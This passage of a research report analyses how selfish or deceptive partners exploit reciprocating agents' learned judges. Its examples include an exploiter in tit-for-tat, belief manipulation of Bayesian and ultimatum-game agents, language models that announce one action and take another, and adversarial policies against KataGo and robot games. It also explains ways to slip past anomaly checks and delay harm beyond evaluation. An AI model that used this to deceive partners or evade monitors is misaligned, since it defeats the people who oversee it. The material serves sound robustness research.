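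In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The table shows average rewards per step over 4,000 steps, with the agent's reward first. An "honest" partner is another learning tit-for-tat agent. The number after an honest partner is the cutoff it uses, and the number after an exploiter is the cutoff it assumes the agent uses.

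| Partner | Agent with cutoff 0.55 | Agent with cutoff 0.75 | Agent with cutoff 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.55 | −1.28 / −1.20 | −1.44 / −0.97 | −1.21 / −1.06 |
| Honest, 0.75 | −0.97 / −1.48 | −1.13 / −1.10 | −1.12 / −1.10 |
| Honest, 0.95 | −0.98 / −1.38 | −1.09 / −1.13 | −1.11 / −1.11 |
| Exploiter, 0.55 | −1.03 / −1.41 | −1.19 / −1.11 | −1.20 / −1.06 |
| Exploiter, 0.75 | −1.06 / −1.43 | −1.25 / −1.11 | −1.27 / −1.03 |
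| Exploiter, 0.95 | −0.91 / −1.81 | −1.21 / −1.35 | −1.41 / −0.98 |

Exploitation is clearest in the bottom right corner. With both cutoffs at 0.95, two honest agents got −1.11 each. When an exploiter with the right cutoff replaced one of them, the remaining agent's reward fell by 0.30 to −1.41, while the exploiter got −0.98, 0.13 more than with honest play.

These are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 0.1. If both averages in a comparison have a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of their difference is about 0.14. The agent's loss is then about twice the standard error, which is fairly good evidence that the exploiter harmed it. The exploiter's gain is smaller than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

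The table shows a similar result without any exploiter. When an honest partner with the strict cutoff of 0.55 played an agent with a cutoff of 0.75, the agent got −1.44 and the partner −0.97. This is probably because the stricter partner more often mistook the agent's early blunders for defection and punished them. False alarms may have lowered an honest player's score about as much as deliberate exploitation did.

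The exploiter also had to guess the cutoff correctly. When it assumed 0.95 and the agent used 0.55, it defected too freely and got −1.81. If the agent was equally likely to use each of the three cutoffs, an exploiter that assumed 0.95 would average −1.38, while an honest partner with a cutoff of 0.95 would average −1.21. An exploiter that assumed a stricter cutoff took less risk but gained less from the lenient agent.

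Clifton and Riché treated the table as a game between two designers, one choosing the agent's cutoff and the other choosing either an honest partner or an exploiter. In their calculated equilibrium, the first designer uses a cutoff of 0.95 with 88% probability and 0.55 otherwise. The second deploys the exploiter only 12% of the time, because the occasional strict agent makes exploitation risky. These probabilities depend on differences smaller than the standard errors, so their exact values mean little.

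Over longer play, every pairing returned to cooperation, including those with exploiters. In the final ten episodes, average payoffs were within 0.03 of −1, the reward for mutual cooperation. The exploiter with the right cutoff also ended up cooperating in Coins. Clifton and Riché suggest that it eventually predicted punishment for defecting.

Part of the reason may be that the players explore less as training goes on, so they defect by accident less often and deliberate defections are easier to detect. If a cooperative learner's rate of accidental defections in the earlier example fell from 5% to 1%, each defection would count twice as heavily against the partner that defected on 25% of its moves. That partner would then be punished even at a cutoff of 0.95.

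The exploiter starts with the test's procedure and the cutoff to simulate. An ordinary learner would have to infer both from its rewards and from punishments that begin only at the end of an episode. Any of the last 20 moves, or earlier ones, could have caused those punishments.

The exploiter relies on the test's allowance for accidents. Its success does not demonstrate a blind spot, because every defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is visible. Some of the agent's losses may have come from errors in its two models, but Clifton and Riché did not repeat the games with exact models to check.

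### How close these experiments come to a direct test

A direct test would train a selfish partner against a frozen agent with a learned judge, in a game with many states, without telling the partner how the judge works. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions, though one elsewhere may. Morri and colleagues came closest. Their frozen agent had a learned Q-function, and a partner trained with PPO had to learn the consequences of defection for itself, but they tested it only in small games. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a larger game, but with rollouts instead of a learned Q-function.

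Lerer and Peysakhovich already had most of what this test requires. One could train the same selfish learner, with some memory of past play, against two versions of their Coins agent that differ only in whether the judge uses rollouts or the learned Q-function. If the learner cooperated with the first version but stole from the second, errors in the Q-function would be the likely cause. Rescoring the unpunished thefts with a large batch of rollouts would show which ones the Q-function had undervalued.

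## Experiments on agents that infer a partner's intentions

Some reciprocating agents infer what a partner wants from its moves, and cooperate if it seems to want what a cooperator would. A selfish partner can try to mislead such an agent by cooperating when that sacrifices little and defecting when the agent is likely to find an innocent explanation. In one set of simulations, a partner designed to manipulate its victim's beliefs kept 40% to 70% more than the victim expected. The victim had no trained network, so its mistakes were not blind spots in the sense used so far.

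### One update in numbers

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises its own payoff plus the partner's payoff, with the partner's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to the partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. For example, it will give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3 whenever that probability is above a third.

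The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute its belief about its partner's type. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that this type would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Here is a simplified example with invented error rates. The partner is either a cooperator or selfish, and the agent starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Each type takes its intended action 95% of the time and slips otherwise. The partner now gets a chance to give the agent something at no cost. A cooperator would give 95% of the time. A selfish partner has nothing to gain or lose, so it would give half the time. If the partner gives, the agent's belief that it is a cooperator becomes:

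(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

After five free gifts, the agent's belief that its partner is a cooperator is 0.96. If the partner then refuses to give up 1 point to give 3, the belief falls to 0.57, which is still high enough for the agent to keep giving. This update assumes that a cooperator refuses only by accident, 5% of the time, while a selfish partner refuses 95% of the time. If the partner had refused at the start, the belief would have dropped to 0.05 and the agent would have stopped giving.

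Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues generated games by drawing the cost of each option at random. With the average cost set to 1, about 37% of the options to give would cost nothing.

A partner can also exploit the agent by giving when little is at stake and refusing when a lot is. The agent treats a slip as equally likely however much it costs the other player, so refusing a gift worth 100 points counts against the partner no more than refusing one worth 3.

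A partner can also disguise defection as retaliation. The agent tracks what its partner probably believes about it, because even a cooperator would refuse to help somebody who seemed selfish. If the agent accidentally refuses to help and the partner refuses in return, the agent learns little about whether the partner is selfish.

### Opponents of the Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in evolutionary simulations, in which strategies that earn more become more common. In their generated games, it competed with selfish players and with altruists who valued everyone's payoff equally. It became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. In nine-round games, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors.

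In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponents included:

- players that always cooperated or always defected
- tit-for-tat and a more generous version of it
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid well and otherwise switches
- Forgiver, which retaliates once and then returns to cooperation
- an extortion strategy, designed to earn more than its partner

The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly every setting tested. Any of these opponents that could do well by exploiting it should have spread at its expense, so its prevalence is reasonable evidence that none of them could.

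However, the agent's prior gave a probability of 0.5 to its own type and divided the rest among the other types in the tournament, so it never met a partner it had no model of. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that its behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", and that the agent would catch a false signaller after a few defections, but they do not test this against a partner designed to fake the signal.

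The claim is doubtful for a partner that builds up trust first, because the agent forgives errors more readily as it becomes more certain. Suppose that in the two-type example, both players decide in each of 20 rounds whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. A partner cooperates in the first ten rounds and defects in the last ten. Before the final round, the agent still believes with probability 0.95 that the partner is a cooperator, so it cooperates in every round. The partner earns 50 points instead of the 40 it would get from steady cooperation, and the agent earns 10 instead of 40. Tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, leaving the partner with 23 points.

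### A deeper reasoner against a shallower one

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built a partner that plans around its victim's inference. They studied players with different *depths of mentalising*, the number of layers of reasoning about other players' reasoning that a player can handle.

The main example is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender has 1 point and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the point as offered. If it rejects, neither gets anything, so rejection works as a punishment.

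The receiver assumes that senders do not reason about it. It considers three types of sender, one that makes random offers and two self-interested ones that differ in how much they insist on keeping. Rejecting a low offer can push a self-interested sender to offer more. Rejection has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from one.

The deceiver can simulate the receiver and predict how each offer will change the receiver's beliefs. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low offers do not contradict the receiver's conclusion. The receiver considers a random sender the most likely explanation throughout the game.

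On average, the less demanding kind of deceptive sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the more demanding kind kept 70% more. These figures show how badly the receiver was misled, but not how much more the sender earned than it would have by playing openly. Alon and colleagues found similar manipulation in a zero-sum game in which only one player knew which of two payoff tables applied.

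The deceiver in the ultimatum game pretends that punishment won't change its behaviour, rather than pretending to be cooperative. This trick works only on an agent that considers whether punishment will change its partner's behaviour. It wouldn't work on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which punishes whenever the debit is large enough.

Like Clifton and Riché's exploiter, the deceiver has much more information than a partner learning by trial and error, because it knows how the receiver updates its beliefs and chooses its actions.

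### Responding to behaviour that fits no known type

Alon and colleagues argue that the receiver cannot simply add the deceiver to its list of possible senders. The deceiver's plan depends on a model of the receiver, so the receiver would have to reason about a player that was already reasoning about it. They propose that the receiver instead watch for behaviour that none of its models explains.

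The method checks the partner against each type on the list in two ways. The first is to test whether the partner's actions look typical of that type. For a random sender, the receiver can compare how often each offer appears with how often it should. When offers depend on earlier rounds, the receiver compresses the real sequence and simulated sequences with gzip, a file compression program. If the real sequence compresses unusually well, it is probably too repetitive. The second is to test whether the receiver's total reward is within the normal range for simulated games with that type.

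If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it rejects all further offers. These rejections hurt both players, but a deceiver that can predict them has a reason to avoid triggering them.

In the ultimatum game, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers instead of making only low ones.

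A lower ratio does not necessarily mean a higher reward for the receiver. For example, if the sender's reward falls from 9 points to 3.6 and the receiver's from 3 to 2, the ratio drops by 40%, from 3 to 1.8, but the receiver loses a third of its reward. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be fairer but yield less reward. Against the less demanding deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. With most settings, the more demanding deceiver declined to engage because it would have had to make offers that gave away too much.

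Strict settings also caused false alarms, leading the receiver to reject truly random senders, which never respond to punishment. The published pseudocode suggests that this can happen easily. In the setting that produced the 40% reduction, the receiver accepts only total rewards between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A truly random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time at any given round, and a single failure rules it out. A deceiver can choose its offers to stay inside the range, so it may pass this check more easily than the random sender it is imitating.

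The reward check also triggers when the receiver does better than expected, so an unusually generous partner can set it off. Alon and colleagues suggest making it react only to low rewards. No combination of settings was best against both deceivers and the random sender.

### A missing type or a faulty network

The receiver in the ultimatum game misjudges the sender because its list of sender types doesn't include one that plans around the receiver's beliefs. Calculating more precisely wouldn't help, because the random sender is the best explanation on the list. Neither this receiver nor the Bayesian Reciprocator uses a trained network to judge its partner.

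Even when the partner's true type is on the agent's list, a trained network could introduce a separate error by misjudging what that type would do. In a game like Coins, the agent needs to know how likely each type of partner is to make each move in a given position, and it would normally get those probabilities from trained policies. Suppose a cooperator would take the agent's coin 1% of the time and a selfish partner 90% of the time. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that its partner is a cooperator, it should lower that to about 0.01 after the partner takes its coin. But if the network has seen few positions like this one and gives both types a 50% chance of taking the coin, the probability stays at 0.5.

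With a small change, the replay test from the start of this report can separate the two errors. One replays the partner's moves using the correct probabilities for every type on the list. If the agent's belief falls far enough to trigger punishment, the error came from the network. If the belief stays high, the cause may be a missing type or a rule that is too forgiving. One can then add the partner's actual strategy to the list and repeat the test.

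These errors need different remedies. More training data could correct the probabilities for a theft in Coins, but no amount of data about random and self-interested senders would reveal a sender that deliberately alternates between the two behaviors.

### Language models that rate their partners

Language models can also judge a partner's behaviour without an explicit list of types. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model made a private plan, announced what it would do and then chose an action. It then gave every other player a trust score from 1 to 5 and saw those scores when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6.

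The largest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 points if all order the expensive one. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 3.8 points, whatever the others order, and each of the others loses 1.2. The table shows average payoffs per round when one Llama model, announcing first, played with four copies of another model.

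| Other four players | Llama's payoff | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

GPT and Claude each averaged 2.00 in groups of their own kind, so they benefited from Llama's presence. The payoffs imply that GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish in almost every round. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 30% of rounds with GPT and about half of rounds with Claude.

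Shi and colleagues explain the gap by saying that Llama behaves as if announcements were commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. The models' deception rates fit this explanation for GPT but not for Claude. The GPT models were deceptive 79% of the time, which suggests that they often promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The Claude models were deceptive only 14% of the time, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. Yet Llama lost more to the Claude models, which were more open about defecting, than to the GPT models.

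It is also unclear whether Llama misjudged its partners or judged them correctly and cooperated anyway. When five Llama models played together, they announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and they gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07. In mixed groups of GPT and Claude, trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 because the players began to announce their orders honestly, although they all kept ordering the expensive dish. The trust score therefore seems to measure whether a player does what it announced more than whether it cooperates, so a partner could earn a high score by defecting openly.

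The advantage over Llama was not consistent either. When two Llama models played with three GPT models, Llama averaged 4.38 and GPT about 1.53. None of the models had been trained to exploit the others, and a player that always ordered the expensive dish would have profited from Llama's cheap orders without knowing how Llama judged its partners.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) also measures payoffs between language models, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that ends at a random time. Its main score is a model's average payoff over all its matches, which combines gains from cooperation and exploitation. Each model earns 2 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection, while a model that defects against a cooperator earns 3. A model could average 1.5 points through mutual cooperation in three-quarters of rounds and mutual defection in the rest, or by exploiting its partner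 in half the rounds and scoring nothing in the others.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* comes closer to the direct test described in the previous section, because its selfish learners trained against language models that did not change. The paper reports that GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning effort was too cooperative, and that greedy agents trained with reinforcement learning could exploit it.

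One of their games shows how this can happen. Two players repeatedly propose how to divide hats, books and balls, whose values to each player are public. If the players together ask for more of an item than there is, they receive it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, each worth 10 points to the partner and 1 to the agent, and ten books with the values reversed. If each player asks only for the items it values more, both get 100 points. If the partner asks for everything while the agent continues to ask only for books, the partner gets all the hats and half the books. It earns 105 points and the agent earns 50. (These quantities are invented, but the division rule is the one in the paper.)

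The researchers then trained a more robust agent with Advantage Alignment. This method encourages actions that help the partner if the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and discourages them if it has been doing worse. The agent needs information about its partner's rewards during training but not during play.

They report that a new selfish learner trained against a frozen copy of this agent did not exploit it, and that the agent steered learning partners towards cooperation. But the games reveal both players' proposals after each round, and the version where players exchange messages and have private information about how much they value the coins also reveals that information before the next round. The agent can therefore see a greedy proposal, and has much less to infer than a judge in Coins that must estimate a move's long-term effects. The agent also has no separate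 score to compare with the true values, so the result doesn't show how accurately it judged its partner.

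## Adversarial policies against frozen game-playing networks

Selfish learners have done much better against frozen opponents in competitive games. Several groups have trained a new learner against a frozen player. The learner won by creating situations in which the player's network makes bad mistakes, sometimes even against a player that would beat any human. Researchers call the learner's behaviour an adversarial policy and the frozen player the victim. In most of these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so a partner may not be able to exploit a reciprocating agent's judge in the same way.

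### Training against a frozen opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked players that other researchers had trained for simulated robot games. Because the victim's policy never changed, the attacker could treat its responses as part of the environment, and learning to beat it was an ordinary one-player problem.

The learner played the victim repeatedly, receiving a positive reward for each win and a negative one for each loss or draw. PPO, the algorithm that also trained Morri and colleagues' selfish partner, used these rewards to update the learner's policy. The learner could observe the position of the victim's body but had no access to the victim's network. Each learner trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, so the attack needed less than 3% as many.

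There were four games:

- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line.
- *Kick and Defend* is a football penalty shoot-out.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoid robots each try to stay standing until the other falls.
- *Sumo Ants* has the same rules but uses four-legged robots.

The result was clearest in *You Shall Not Pass*, where a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

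In *Sumo Humans* a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. But the method doesn't always find a serious weakness. Against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won, and it performed poorly in *Sumo Ants*.

### Evidence that the victim's network was misled

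To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it by replacing the part of its input that gives the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, which had beaten it in 86% of games when visible. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

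The strangeness of the blocker's behaviour doesn't explain the result on its own. Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% in *Kick and Defend*. Most victims handled unfamiliar behaviour unless a learner had searched for behaviour that would make them fail. Similarly, a learned judge may score most off-path states well enough but be badly wrong in a few that a partner can find.

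Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced inside the victims' networks, then measured how well the activity produced by other opponents fitted it. Activity against the adversary fitted worst, with random moves only slightly better. In *Sumo Humans*, however, some ordinary opponents produced activity as unusual as random moves did, so unusual activity isn't proof that a network is making mistakes.

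Finally, they compared the two sumo games to test whether victims are easier to fool when the adversary controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim observes, but only 15 for a four-legged one. As they had predicted, the adversary won much less often in the four-legged game. But a four-legged robot is also steadier, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the observations from that of the body.

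### Attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. (A different Wang is behind the cooperation-degree network.) KataGo's network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of its chance of winning. Before moving, the program usually searches possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is called its number of visits.

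The attackers had more access than a self-interested partner would have. They could run KataGo's network on any position, though they couldn't read its weights. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program. It therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a set level.

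A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It stopped working once KataGo used more than a little search, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it completely.

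Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule. This one also worked on the original program, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Using 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than 10 percentage points.

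Training the second adversary took about a million games and 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version trained with about half as much compute already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a chain of stones that joins up with itself in a loop. It first places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a loop of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop. KataGo could still save the loop with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his have difficulty judging such groups, which are normally very rare.

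The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the paper's authors, who was new to the game, beat it. The weakness it exploited was also specific to certain networks. Attacks that worked on the latest version of KataGo often failed against much older and weaker versions, and the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

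Human players could use the idea more widely. One author, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot available on the server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs. Once someone has found such a weakness, people can exploit it without access to the network or many practice games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retraining KataGo on cyclic positions narrowed the weakness but didn't remove it.

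### KataGo's estimate of its own chances

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game that it lost. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. In one game that the Go expert analysed, KataGo could no longer save the loop after move 189, but play continued for another 109 moves.

The error was just as large in the passing attack. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games, yet its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% after its last move. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when the program was one move from losing by about 86.

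The adversary's own network, which had trained on such games, estimated the adversary's chance of winning them at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. A network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the adversary's games were so unlike the ones KataGo had played against itself.

KataGo's error is directly relevant to judges that use learned values. Its network badly underestimated how well its opponent was doing, and in a game with one winner, an estimate of KataGo's chances is also an estimate of its opponent's. The debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat is the same kind of estimate, because it measures how much the partner stands to gain.

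A debit is the difference between two values in the same state. If the network undervalues the partner's prospects by 20 points whichever action the partner takes, the error cancels out. The judge goes wrong only if it misestimates the difference in value between the selfish action and the cooperative one.

A slow trap like the cyclic attack could produce that error. Suppose a partner makes a move that will earn it an extra 20 points later. The move is really worth 30 and the cooperative alternative 10, but the network doesn't detect the trap and values both at 10, so the debit is zero. A few steps later the gain is unavoidable, and the network correctly values every move open to the partner at 30. The debit is zero again because all the options are equally good. The total never includes the 20 points, even though the network has corrected its estimate.

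If the partner still had to make one more selfish move to collect the points, the judge would compare 30 with 10 and record the full debit at that moment. Theft in Coins works this way, because the partner has to step onto the coin. Cases where no further selfish move is needed are more likely in games where an early move has lasting effects, such as letting a river become too dirty for apples to grow. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation has the same weakness as the debit, since it also compares two actions in a single state. Consequentialist conditional cooperation avoids this weakness because it would register the harm when the agent's rewards fell.

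### Newer attacks and third parties

More recent work suggests that frozen players are still easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies trained with several methods, including some that use a population of opponents. An ordinary PPO learner eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method. A policy trained in a single-player version of the task was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained against an opponent.

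Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used two language models to make the attacker's search more efficient. The first writes several candidate reward functions, and the attacker trains briefly with each. The second picks the function that worked best, and the first then tries to improve it. In the humanoid sumo game, for example, such a function can reward the attacker for unbalancing its opponent, not only for winning.

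Jiang and colleagues also trained the attacker to focus on critical states, where the victim's total reward falls sharply if a random action replaces its own. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks. However, their attacker needs a designer who wants the victim to fail, and it can see everything the victim observes. A partner that only pursues its own reward has neither advantage.

An attacker can harm its victim without playing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that took no direct part in the victims' task but could affect their shared surroundings. They report that the bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the combat game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving scenarios.

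The bystanders couldn't see the victims' rewards, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystanders only for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delays to their task. In a social dilemma with several players, a bystander might use similar methods to make one reciprocating agent mistake another's behaviour for defection. A self-interested bystander would learn to do this only if it benefited from the resulting punishment, perhaps by having more apples to collect.

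Many adversarial policies are easy to spot because the behavior is obviously abnormal, such as a robot lying on the floor instead of blocking its opponent. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, studied a subtler attacker that behaves normally most of the time and follows the adversarial policy with probability ε at each step. In robot sumo, they produced much less conspicuous attacks that won as often as unrestricted ones.

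They also proved a limit on the damage. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and δ is the discount factor, then:

change in victim's expected total reward ≤ 2ε / (1 − δ)²

This bound can offer real protection in a short game, but it offers very little in a long one. With δ at 0.98, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins training, the victim can earn at most 50 points in total. If an attacker misbehaves on just 1% of steps, the bound allows the victim to lose up to all 50. It therefore doesn't rule out serious exploitation by a partner that cooperates 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when δ is close to 1, so it doesn't show that such exploitation is possible either.

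### Attacks in cooperative and mixed-motive games

The basic method doesn't require the players to have opposite interests. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) defines it for games in which both players can gain or lose together, with an adversary that maximises its own reward. In principle, then, a self-interested partner could use it directly against a frozen reciprocating agent.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an attacker tries to minimise its partner's reward in a cooperative game. In one of the paper's games, two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. The attacker learned to collect no coins, so every victim scored zero. This revealed nothing about the victims, since no player could have done well with such a partner.

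Lauffer and colleagues therefore restricted the attacker to behaviour that would be the best response to some possible partner. They trained the attacker to maximise its own reward alongside a third player, the manipulator, and trained the manipulator to steer the attacker towards habits that would also harm the victim.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and are jointly rewarded for the dishes they deliver. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the attacker. It had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise round the kitchen, but the attacker moved anticlockwise, so the two blocked each other.

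Moving anticlockwise is reasonable, and the victim's inability to adapt is a weakness. But the cooks share their reward, so the attacker also scored 4.6. A partner free to maximise its own reward with this victim would have learned to go clockwise. The experiment shows that training for cooperation can leave a network very brittle, but not that a partner can gain from that brittleness.

The coin game also shows that a victim can look robust under one method of searching for attacks and be vulnerable under another. In a version where players couldn't see each other, one form of the attack barely affected a victim trained by self-play, which scored 0.96 against it and 0.98 in training. Another form searched for behaviour that a different player could handle but the victim couldn't, and it reduced the victim's score to 0.16.

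*PIMbot* (2023) describes an attacker that pursues its own interests in a social dilemma between robots that can pay one another rewards to encourage helpful behaviour. The attacker can ignore the payments it receives and pursue only its own reward from the game. It can also send fake payments that lead the others to act in its favour, because they don't check what they receive. Its aims are much closer to those of a self-interested partner, but it exploits a channel that the other players trust and doesn't need to find behaviour that a judge would score wrongly.

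### Reasons to expect similar weaknesses in learned judges

A partner can practice against a frozen reciprocating agent without limit, as KataGo's adversary could against KataGo. The 20 million training steps that Gleave and colleagues used would amount to about 40,000 games of Coins at 500 steps each, which would be easy to run.

A judge learned from cooperative play is probably more vulnerable in one respect than KataGo, which learned by competing against itself. When two copies of a program compete, each has a reason to look for the other's weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues point out that such training tends to remove the weaknesses that are easiest to find. Lauffer and colleagues note that players that share a reward instead learn to avoid one another's weaknesses, because exploiting them would hurt both. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their cooperative policies with a shared reward,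 so a Q-function learned from ordinary play between those policies would never have been trained on games with a partner looking for its mistakes.

An error in a judge's score can also do damage more directly than an error in a Go program's estimate. A Go program that misjudges a position may still choose a good move, especially if it searches ahead, but a reciprocating agent decides whether to punish based only on the judge's score.

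### Reasons to expect fewer profitable weaknesses

In Go, every serious blunder by the victim helps the adversary, but in a social dilemma, many of the agent's mistakes would hurt the partner too. For example, a partner in Coins might find a position that makes the agent stand still. If the coin on the board is the agent's, no new coin will appear until somebody takes it, so the partner must either steal it and risk punishment or miss out on reward as well. The partner can use only errors that increase its own reward, which may be a small share of the total.

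Punishment also makes the search harder. Suppose the judge correctly scores nine thefts in ten at 1 point, misses the tenth, and punishes the partner by 1.5 times the measured debit. A partner that steals every coin gains 10 points from ten thefts and loses 13.5 to punishment, a net loss of 3.5, so a learner that starts with crude attempts may give up stealing altogether. To make a net gain, it has to learn which thefts the judge misses while most of its attempts lose points. If the judge missed more than a third of thefts, stealing every coin would gain points overall, and even a crude learner should discover that.

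Experimenting is riskier for a selfish partner than it was for KataGo's adversary. The adversary began by losing, so experimenting couldn't lower its reward, and its designers let it practise on weaker opponents. A selfish partner already earns a good reward by cooperating, and it has no series of easier judges to practise on. How hard it is to find an exploit will depend on whether the situations the judge gets wrong share a recognisable feature. The Go positions that KataGo misjudges all contain cyclic groups, which is why people could learn the attack.

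The small size of many social-dilemma games may offer some protection. KataGo's second adversary set up its loops and won only on boards of at least 12×12. The first adversary won on every size down to 7×7, but even a 7×7 Go board has far more possible arrangements than Coins. Each point can be empty or hold a black or white stone, which gives about 2 × 10²³ arrangements, though not all are legal. Coins on a 5×5 board has only 27,600 arrangements of two players and one coin, if no two share a square. A training run of 20 million steps could visit each of them more than 700 times on average.

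That would help a judge recognise the positions but not necessarily the thefts, which may never occur in the cooperative play used to train its Q-function, however small the board is.

A judge that uses rollouts should be harder to fool than one that relies on a single network estimate. The KataGo results partly support this, since the adversary won less often as KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues also found that 500,000 visits led to a winning move in eight of ten positions where KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits.

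However, adversaries also adapted to search. In games the adversary won, the gap between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the earliest possible capture averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo searched little and 8.4 when it searched a lot. The adversary had apparently learned to set traps further in advance. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still didn't find the right move with 1 billion visits.

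This evidence applies only partly to rollouts. KataGo's search usually stops before the end of the game and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so an error in the network can persist even after a lot of search. A rollout instead adds up the rewards the simulated players receive. A partner might still learn to delay its gains until after the last simulated turn, much as the adversary learned to set longer traps.

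If an agent judges its partner by the agent's own rewards, the partner can't hide harm but can postpone it. KataGo's estimate recovered only after a single capture had decided the game. A reciprocating agent that detects harm late can still punish its partner, if enough of the game remains for the punishment to outweigh what the partner has gained.

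## Attempts to make judges harder to fool

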